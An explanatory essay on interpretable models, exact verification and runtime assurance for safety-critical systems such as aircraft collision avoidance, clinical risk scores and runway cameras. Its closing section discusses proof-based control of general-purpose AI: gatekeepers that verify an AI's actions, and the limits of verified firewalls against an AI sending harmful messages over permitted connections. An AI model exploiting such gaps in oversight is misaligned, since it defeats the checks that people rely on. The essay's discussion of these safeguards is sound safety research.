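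The algorithm does not have to try every tree. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) explains that once the first test is fixed, the best tree combines the best smaller tree for each side of the split. The algorithm can also rule out many trees without trying them. If it has already found one with a score of 0.20, it can ignore all trees with more than 20 leaves, because their leaves alone would add at least 0.21 to the score. CORELS, which produced the arrest rules, minimizes a similar score for rule lists and found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

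Rudin's 2025 paper attributes trees' reputation for poor predictions to older algorithms that choose one test at a time. The results in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* support this only in part. Across 79 classification data sets, optimal trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but slightly less accurate. The optimal trees could use only yes-or-no inputs, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

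A scoring system adds up points for a few facts about a person and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have created hundreds of them by hand. An algorithm can also create one by choosing a whole number of points from −10 to 10 for each input. It minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for every input given nonzero points.

Rounding the weights from logistic regression to whole numbers is easy but often works badly. If three inputs each have a weight of 0.4, they all round to zero, and the score of someone with all three omits a combined 1.2. Trying every combination of whole-number weights is also impractical, because ten inputs with 21 possible weights each allow about 17 trillion.

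The RiskSLIM algorithm replaces the curved error function with flat surfaces that lie below it, which are easier to minimize. When it finds a whole-number solution, it adds a surface that touches the true function at that point and tries again. If there are not too many inputs, it can often find the best or nearly the best scoring system within minutes. One of its systems predicts arrest within three years from only five terms, each of which adds or subtracts one point.

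An additive model has the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …, where each function uses only one or two inputs. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) takes each input in turn, fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only that input, and repeats this many times. The trees for each input add up to a single curve that a person can look at. The EBM can then add terms for a few pairs of inputs. The braking rule suits this form because 2 × speed − distance is a sum of one-input terms. The drug example needs a two-input term.

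### How large the accuracy gap is

Recent benchmarks support Rudin's claim that simple models often come close to the best, but complicated models still win most comparisons. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets and ranked them by Elo rating, in which a gap of 400 points predicts ten wins for every loss. After tuning, the best neural network scored 1,569, the best boosted trees 1,532 and the EBM 1,292. At those ratings, the boosted trees would beat the EBM on about 80% of data sets.

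Many of these wins are small. The table shows AUCs for seven of the data sets, averaged over several tuned versions of each model.

| Prediction | Linear model | EBM | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Bank customer leaves | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.874 |
| Customer is a good credit risk | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.748 |
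| Fitness club attendance | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| Biological response to a molecule | 0.793 | 0.866 | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| Employee access request | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.883 |

The EBM scored within 0.01 of the best model on six of the seven data sets. The exception is the access requests, where most inputs are codes with many possible values, such as manager or job role. Averaging several versions makes the EBM harder to read, but a single tuned version scored at most 0.003 lower than the averaged one on these data sets.

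The linear model is much less reliable, falling 0.1 behind on bank customers. Rudin's claim therefore holds better for additive models than for logistic regression. In 2025 she called linear models too simple for most such problems.

Across all 51 data sets, the best model's error was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than the boosted trees'. These percentages can look large even when the difference in AUC is tiny. On a data set about failures in truck air-pressure systems, the EBM had an AUC of 0.991 and the best models 0.993. The best models therefore ranked 0.7% of pairs wrongly, about a fifth less than the EBM's 0.9%. A difference that small could be due to chance, but if real, it might matter in a safety-critical system.

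There is less evidence about small trees, because TabArena did not include single trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared interpretable models only with each other. In regression, EBMs came first and decision trees were in the weakest group. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead, and most of the other methods, including trees, performed about equally well. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which tree ensembles were more accurate than single trees and rule lists, but the difference was limited.

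Pretrained tabular models have since widened the gap. These neural networks have already learned from many other tables, so they can make predictions for a new table from its training rows without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1,866 on TabArena, compared with 1,404 for tuned LightGBM. At those ratings, TabPFN-3.5 would beat tuned LightGBM on about 93% of data sets. Its average error appears to be roughly a tenth lower, which would raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.865. By November 2026, another pretrained model, LimiX-2-1016, led the ranking in *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

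Prior Labs lists no interpretable models, but *Thinking in Depth* (2026) includes linear models, which scored 1,033 after tuning, compared with 1,483 for LightGBM and 1,883 for the best pretrained model. A linear model would therefore beat the best pretrained model on fewer than 1% of data sets.

Pretrained models have a less reliable advantage when new cases differ from the training data. Prior Labs found that tuned neural networks still predicted better than the pretrained TabPFN-3.5 for new groups, such as a hospital not in the training data, and for later dates, partly because some of those data sets were very large. Medical and legal models are often used under such conditions, so results on randomly split data may overstate the benefit of pretraining.

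Pretraining can also produce interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that outputs the curves of an additive model in a single step.

### Objections and replies

**Greater accuracy can also save lives.** Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a disease. If a black box finds 900 of them and a readable model finds 890, choosing the readable model means missing ten more patients. This is an objection to preferring readable models even when they are less accurate, but not to Rudin's proposed rule, which bans a black box only when an interpretable model is equally accurate. The hospital would still need to know that the black box's advantage doesn't come from flawed data. The asthma rule also improved predictions on past patients, but acting on it could have killed people.

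**Medicine already uses treatments that nobody fully understands.** London makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. This is a good reason to accept a black box that has improved patients' health in a randomized trial, but a much weaker reason to accept one that has only made accurate predictions about old records. Some asthma patients would have had to suffer before a trial of the pneumonia system could have revealed that it was harming them.

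**People may trust readable models too much.** *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this by having participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. As in the earlier studies of decision trees, most participants were applying a model to individual cases, whereas the pneumonia researchers were experts inspecting a model before anyone used it. The experiment therefore casts doubt on readability as a safeguard during everyday use, but provides less evidence about its value for expert review.

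**Images and text do not come with meaningful inputs.** Rudin agrees that a short list of pixels would explain nothing, and she accepts in her 2025 paper that complicated neural networks dominate vision and language. For images, she proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on. But an ordinary deep network still calculates the resemblance, so a person can see which parts it matched but not why it scored them as similar.

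### Reading a model and proving its properties

A large decision diagram is easy to check, even though it is impossible to read. A small tree can be readable and still be hard to prove safe over hundreds of steps. An additive model whose terms each use only one input is easy to read, and its open-loop properties are easy to check. For example, a program can find the model's lowest possible output in a box-shaped region by adding up the lowest value of each term's curve there. This is harder when terms share inputs, as in a tree ensemble, because the terms may not reach their lowest values at the same point.

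Reading a model can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. A solver could have checked whether asthma ever lowered the neural network's predicted risk, but only if someone had thought to specify that check. The researchers noticed the problem when they read the rules, without looking for it. Reading the grid-world tree likewise revealed that it contained no test for its goal.

Readers can also miss faults that a program would catch, even in a very short model. For a woman with two previous offences, the arrest rules predict no arrest at age 19, because the first rule covers only men, but they predict arrest at 22 and no arrest again at 24. Younger people are generally more likely to be arrested again, so the switch to "arrest" between 19 and 22 is probably a side effect of keeping the list short. A program would find this fault immediately if someone used it to check whether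 growing older could ever change the prediction from "no arrest" to "arrest".

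## When exact checking should decide the choice of model

A program can check the arrest rules instantly, but only against a property that someone has written down, and no such property specifies who will actually be arrested. Exact checking is therefore very valuable for some systems and nearly useless for others. A designer can tell which kind they have by asking six questions in order.

### Six questions

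1. Is there a precise property or a reference table to check against? If not, the designer has to choose by measured performance and readability. If there are only a few properties, a proof covers only those.
2. Are the inputs few enough to enumerate? At a million cases per second, a billion cases take 17 minutes, a trillion take 12 days and a quadrillion take 32 years. If a program can get through them all, it can check a network with rounded inputs as thoroughly as a table, so checkability is no longer a reason to prefer the table.
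3. Does an exact model fit the memory and time budget? It makes sense to try a plain table of decisions first, then a decision diagram, and only then a network with a stored list of its errors. The model also has to keep everything the system uses, such as scores that it averages.
4. How much performance does the exact model lose? A lossless copy of a table loses nothing at the grid points, but a small tree may lose a lot. The designer should compare outcomes such as near-collisions, because a high rate of agreement can hide the dangerous errors.
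5. How severe is one undetected error? The worse it is, the more average performance a designer should give up for a proof.
6. How often will the model change? Every retraining cancels the earlier proofs, which matters little if a program can repeat them overnight and a great deal if experts have to review them again.

If an exact model fits and has no drawbacks, the designer should use it. The last two questions matter mainly when the exact model has drawbacks.

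How serious a fault is depends partly on how many copies of the model are in use, since they all share it. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about several systems failing together is that they share a software fault. The established defence is to build the backup differently from the main system.

Frequent changes are easier to manage if a correction stays local. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues repair controllers that learn by gradient training but run as circuits of small lookup tables (*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, 2026). A table with six input bits stores one output bit for each of the 64 input combinations. The circuit divides the state space into boxes with one action each. When a safety proof fails, the program looks for a better action in the box where the problem appears. If it is too late for any action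 there to work, as when a car is already going too fast to stop, the program goes back a step and tries again. The repair changes only the chosen boxes, but the program must repeat the closed-loop proof from the first step that the change affects. The method repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks.

### Who would accept an unproved network

König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is good enough for a learned controller in a safety-critical system, and that high-risk uses need a formal proof. Rudin makes a similar demand for readable models, putting the burden of proof on whoever wants a black box. However, none of König's 48 cart-pole runs produced a controller with a proof for all 200 steps, so a designer who strictly required a formal proof could not have used any of them.

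Others put measured risk first, because if a network causes fewer accidents than the alternative, refusing to use it also leads to deaths. London defends black-box medicine on the same grounds. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is sympathetic to part of this position. He values proofs as one method among several, but points out that a proof about the real world depends on a model of the world, and someone has to justify that model too. He would rather engineers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

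The third position is to combine the two kinds of model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping large learned models out of the part of a system that everyone has to trust, and proving properties of the smaller components and interfaces around them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to do this: the complexity that makes learned robot controllers useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. Safety nets are also hybrids, but they correct the network instead of supervising it.

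### A small gain against an unknown fault

Some hypothetical numbers illustrate the disagreement between the first two positions. Suppose a fleet of aircraft has 10 million encounters a year. With an exact table, 20 encounters per million end in an accident, or 200 accidents a year. With a network, the rate is 18 per million, or 180 accidents a year.

Even measuring this gain takes a lot of testing. In 10 million simulated encounters with each system, the difference would be about 20 accidents, which is roughly as much as we would expect from chance. In 100 million encounters, the difference would be about 200 accidents and the variation from chance about 62, so the gain is probably real for encounters like the simulated ones.

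Now suppose there is a rare kind of encounter in which the network always causes an accident and the table never does. The simulations did not include any. The result for the fleet depends on how often this kind of encounter happens in real traffic:

| Frequency of the rare encounter | Accidents a year with the network | Accidents a year with the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per million | 180.3 | 200 |
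| 2 per million | 200 | 200 |
| 5 per million | 230 | 200 |

If the simulations are a fair sample of real traffic, the first row is close to the worst case, because an event that never occurs in 100 million independent trials probably has a true rate below 3 in 100 million. In that case the network prevents almost 20 accidents a year, so insisting on a proof would be a mistake.

But the simulator may omit cases such as slow drones that faster aircraft overtake. The true rate could then be 5 per million, and running the same simulator for longer would never reveal it. **The choice therefore depends on whether the tests represent real use.** The average gain only sets the break-even rate, which is 2 per million here.

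Someone who doubts the simulator can still prefer the network. A 10% chance that the fault exists at a rate of 5 per million adds 5 expected accidents a year, well below the 20 that the network prevents. The chance would have to exceed 40% for the table to result in fewer expected accidents. This reasoning is sensible when errors happen one at a time and operators can withdraw the network after the first few. It is much less convincing when a single error could be a disaster, or when an attacker could create the rare encounter on purpose, because past frequencies are then a poor guide to future ones.

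It is often best to check the doubtful region instead of arguing about its probability. Bak and Tran's backward search took less than a minute to find collisions for slow aircraft. If a similar search showed that the network was safe in the region the simulator left out, the main reason for preferring the table would disappear. The table needs the same check, because the comparison assumed that it handles the rare encounters correctly.

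### A verified controller in reserve

Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller run while a simpler system monitors it. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, a monitor switches control to a verified backup whenever the controlled system nears the edge of its safe region.

On a wet road that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v, so its safety margin is the distance to the obstacle minus v²/4. At 10 metres per second, the network can control the car without any proof about its behaviour until the obstacle is just over 25 metres away, when the backup brakes. If the monitor checks ten times per second, the car can travel another metre before the next check, so the backup has to take over at 26 metres, or slightly earlier if the car might be accelerating.

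*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a smoother version on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates starting the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, immediately. The margin is the smaller of two numbers: the closest the aircraft would come to breaking a limit during the manoeuvre, and how far inside a known safe condition it would be at the end. If the margin is positive, the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in the safe condition.

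Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−β × margin)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to act. If the margin is negative, the formula uses zero. Suppose β is 1, the pilot wants to roll towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second, and the backup would roll away at 20. With a margin of 3, λ is about 0.05 and the aircraft rolls towards the area at 37 degrees per second. With a margin of 0.7, it rolls towards the area at 10. The safety proof works because the backup has full control at the edge of the safe region, where the margin is zero and the aircraft rolls away at 20.

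In September 2024, the team flew 14 test points over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot stood in for the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and out of the forbidden airspace in the others. But it exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. It also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth.

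A related system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has been in service on F-16s for years. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it had saved 12 pilots since September 2014. A later count by the manufacturer, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 13. This is good evidence that a simple automatic backup can save lives, though Auto GCAS supervises a pilot rather than a neural network.

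Runtime assurance moves the proof to other parts of the system, and several things still need proving:

- **The backup works from every state in which it might take over.** On ice that halves the braking force, the car needs 50 metres instead of 25. The VISTA proof uses a model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind.
- **The safe condition at the end really is safe.** After turning away from one forbidden area, an aircraft could be flying towards another. For collision avoidance, the escape also has to work against an intruder that may turn. Singletary and colleagues leave that case to future work.
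- **The monitor knows the true state and acts in time.** If it relies on the same faulty sensor as the network, both can be wrong together.
- **The proof's conditions fit the main controller.** The VISTA theorem assumes that the main controller's commands vary continuously with the aircraft's state. A network that jumps between advisories does not meet that condition as written.

A backup can also keep a vehicle safe but still let it do the wrong thing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulations in which safety checks on the vehicle alone did not ensure that it carried out its mission correctly when the high-level commands were faulty. For example, a car could avoid every collision and still obey an instruction to take the wrong exit. A separate check on the commands is needed to prevent such errors.

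### Three cases

The six questions give different answers for collision avoidance, a clinical risk score and a camera that looks for a runway.

| | Collision avoidance | Clinical risk score | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to check against | Yes, the published tables | A few properties | Almost nothing for whole images |
| Few enough inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact model fits | Advisories yes, scores not yet | Yes | No |
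| Performance lost | None for advisories in known states | Usually small | Not applicable |
| Severity of one error | Possibly hundreds of deaths | Usually one patient, but it can repeat | Possibly hundreds of deaths |
| Changes | Rare | Occasional | Frequent during development |

For collision avoidance with one precisely tracked intruder, decision diagrams are a better choice than a network because they fit in about 12 megabytes and reproduce every advisory. The full ACAS Xu also needs scores, which no published exact model stores within the memory limit. A network with rounded inputs is a reasonable choice there, provided engineers measure its error in every score as well as in the best advisory. Running a network on all 449 million states would take about 12 minutes at the speed Boniol and colleagues measured on a desktop. The engineers would still have to show that the advisories keep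 aircraft apart.

Suppose a clinical score uses five yes-or-no facts and four age bands to predict a patient's risk of death. There are only 2^5 × 4 = 128 kinds of patient, so a doctor could read the entire table in a few minutes. If doctors want the predicted risk never to fall as age rises, a program can confirm that it doesn't. Checking whether a predicted risk of 8% is right requires data on patients' outcomes. If a study of 10,000 patients spread them evenly over the 128 kinds, each kind would have about 78 patients and, at a risk of 8%, about six deaths. The standard deviation of that count is about 2.4, so the study could not reliably distinguish a risk of 8% from one of 5% for a single kind of patient.

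As with the pneumonia model, the reason to prefer the simple score is that experts can read it. Exact checking should not decide this case, and a black-box model with clearly better results in a clinical trial could still be the better choice.

Runway detection needs a neural network, because no lookup table or small decision tree can recognize a runway from pixels. But testing alone could not practically show that the network is reliable enough if the requirement were at most one failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure, which would take a thousand years with a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

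Aviation grades software from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary assurance methods can cover some learned systems up to level C, including one that classifies runway signs. Higher levels need methods designed for AI. Misreading a sign is generally less dangerous than landing in the wrong place, so this result does not extend to a camera that guides a landing.

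The designer can still limit what the camera is allowed to do. Suppose a simple monitor compares the camera's estimate of the runway's position with satellite navigation. If the two differ by more than 15 metres, the monitor orders a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. The monitor has few inputs and is easy to check exactly. Engineers then have to prove that the aircraft can still climb away from every height and speed at which the monitor might act. A proof about the monitor can't show that the camera and the satellite signal rarely fail in the same direction at the same time, so engineers also need separate evidence of that.

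### Does the choice exist for general-purpose AI?

A large language model fails the first three questions. Nobody has a precise definition of a good answer to every request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten fragments. No lookup table or decision tree comes close to matching the model's abilities, so a designer can't replace it with a model that can be checked exactly. The remaining options are to extract something checkable from the network or to prove properties of the software around it.

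Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that proof is the only route to advanced AI with guaranteed safety. Nobody would need to understand the AI, because people could demand a safety proof for each action it recommends. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggested not deploying the most powerful networks at all. Developers would extract what the networks had learned into formally verified software and deploy that instead. He conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of what they have learned.

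Researchers have done this completely only for small networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented a method called MIPS for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward:

1. Train the smallest network that solves the task perfectly in tests.
2. Simplify its weights.
3. Group its hidden states into clusters and write lookup tables that say how each input moves the network between them.
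4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the tables, and print them as a Python program.

For binary addition, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carried bit, so the network had in effect learned a small table. MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had left out tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate on arbitrary tasks would be lower. One step also scales very badly, because MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit combinations. Two bits allow 24 assignments, three allow 40,320 and four allow about 20 trillion.

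In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on the others, in models of up to three billion parameters. They had another language model write short Python programs to imitate the heads, at a total cost of about $150. When the programs replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. The models also did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions.

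This is a large step up in scale from MIPS, but the programs are approximations and replace only part of what each head does. Some of the heads also mattered very little. In TinyLlama, one of the models, switching off up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. Methods that provide real guarantees are still limited to small models, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

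Confining proof to small components looks more practical. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in 2024 to show that powerful AI could work behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. The programme's director explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that training special ones for the task no longer seemed worthwhile. Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It moves £18 million into tools that help AI agents write verified software, starting with cybersecurity, where one intended demonstration is a formally verified firewall.

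The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. In the braking example, checking is easy because the car's margin, distance minus v²/4, stays constant while it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A car that starts braking with a positive margin therefore never reaches the obstacle. Finding such a formula for a complicated system may take an AI a great deal of searching, but a small program can check the result, so nobody has to trust the AI. Ammann also points to an earlier US military programme in which the verified seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood expert attackers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

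Critics reply that such proofs cover much less than people hope. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson notes that engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. He argues that threats involving human bodies or societies are far too complicated to model precisely. Hatfield-Dodds adds that today's tools cannot verify the weights of even a small language model, and that ordinary software will not match machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

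One reader of Dickson's post objected that he was attacking a stronger claim than some of the proposals make. Proving that a DNA synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list is feasible because it only requires comparing strings of letters. That proof offers no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list, but proving that the synthesizer never makes anything harmful would require a model of human biology.

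The critics' objections hold for whole models and for outcomes in the physical world, but they apply much less to verified firewalls and operating systems, because engineers can define exactly what these must do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that securing even those parts would leave AI agents with substantially fewer weaknesses to exploit, and that AI coding tools could make the proofs practical for wide use. A verified firewall can stop an AI system from opening a forbidden connection, but it can't detect whether a message sent over a permitted one is harmful.
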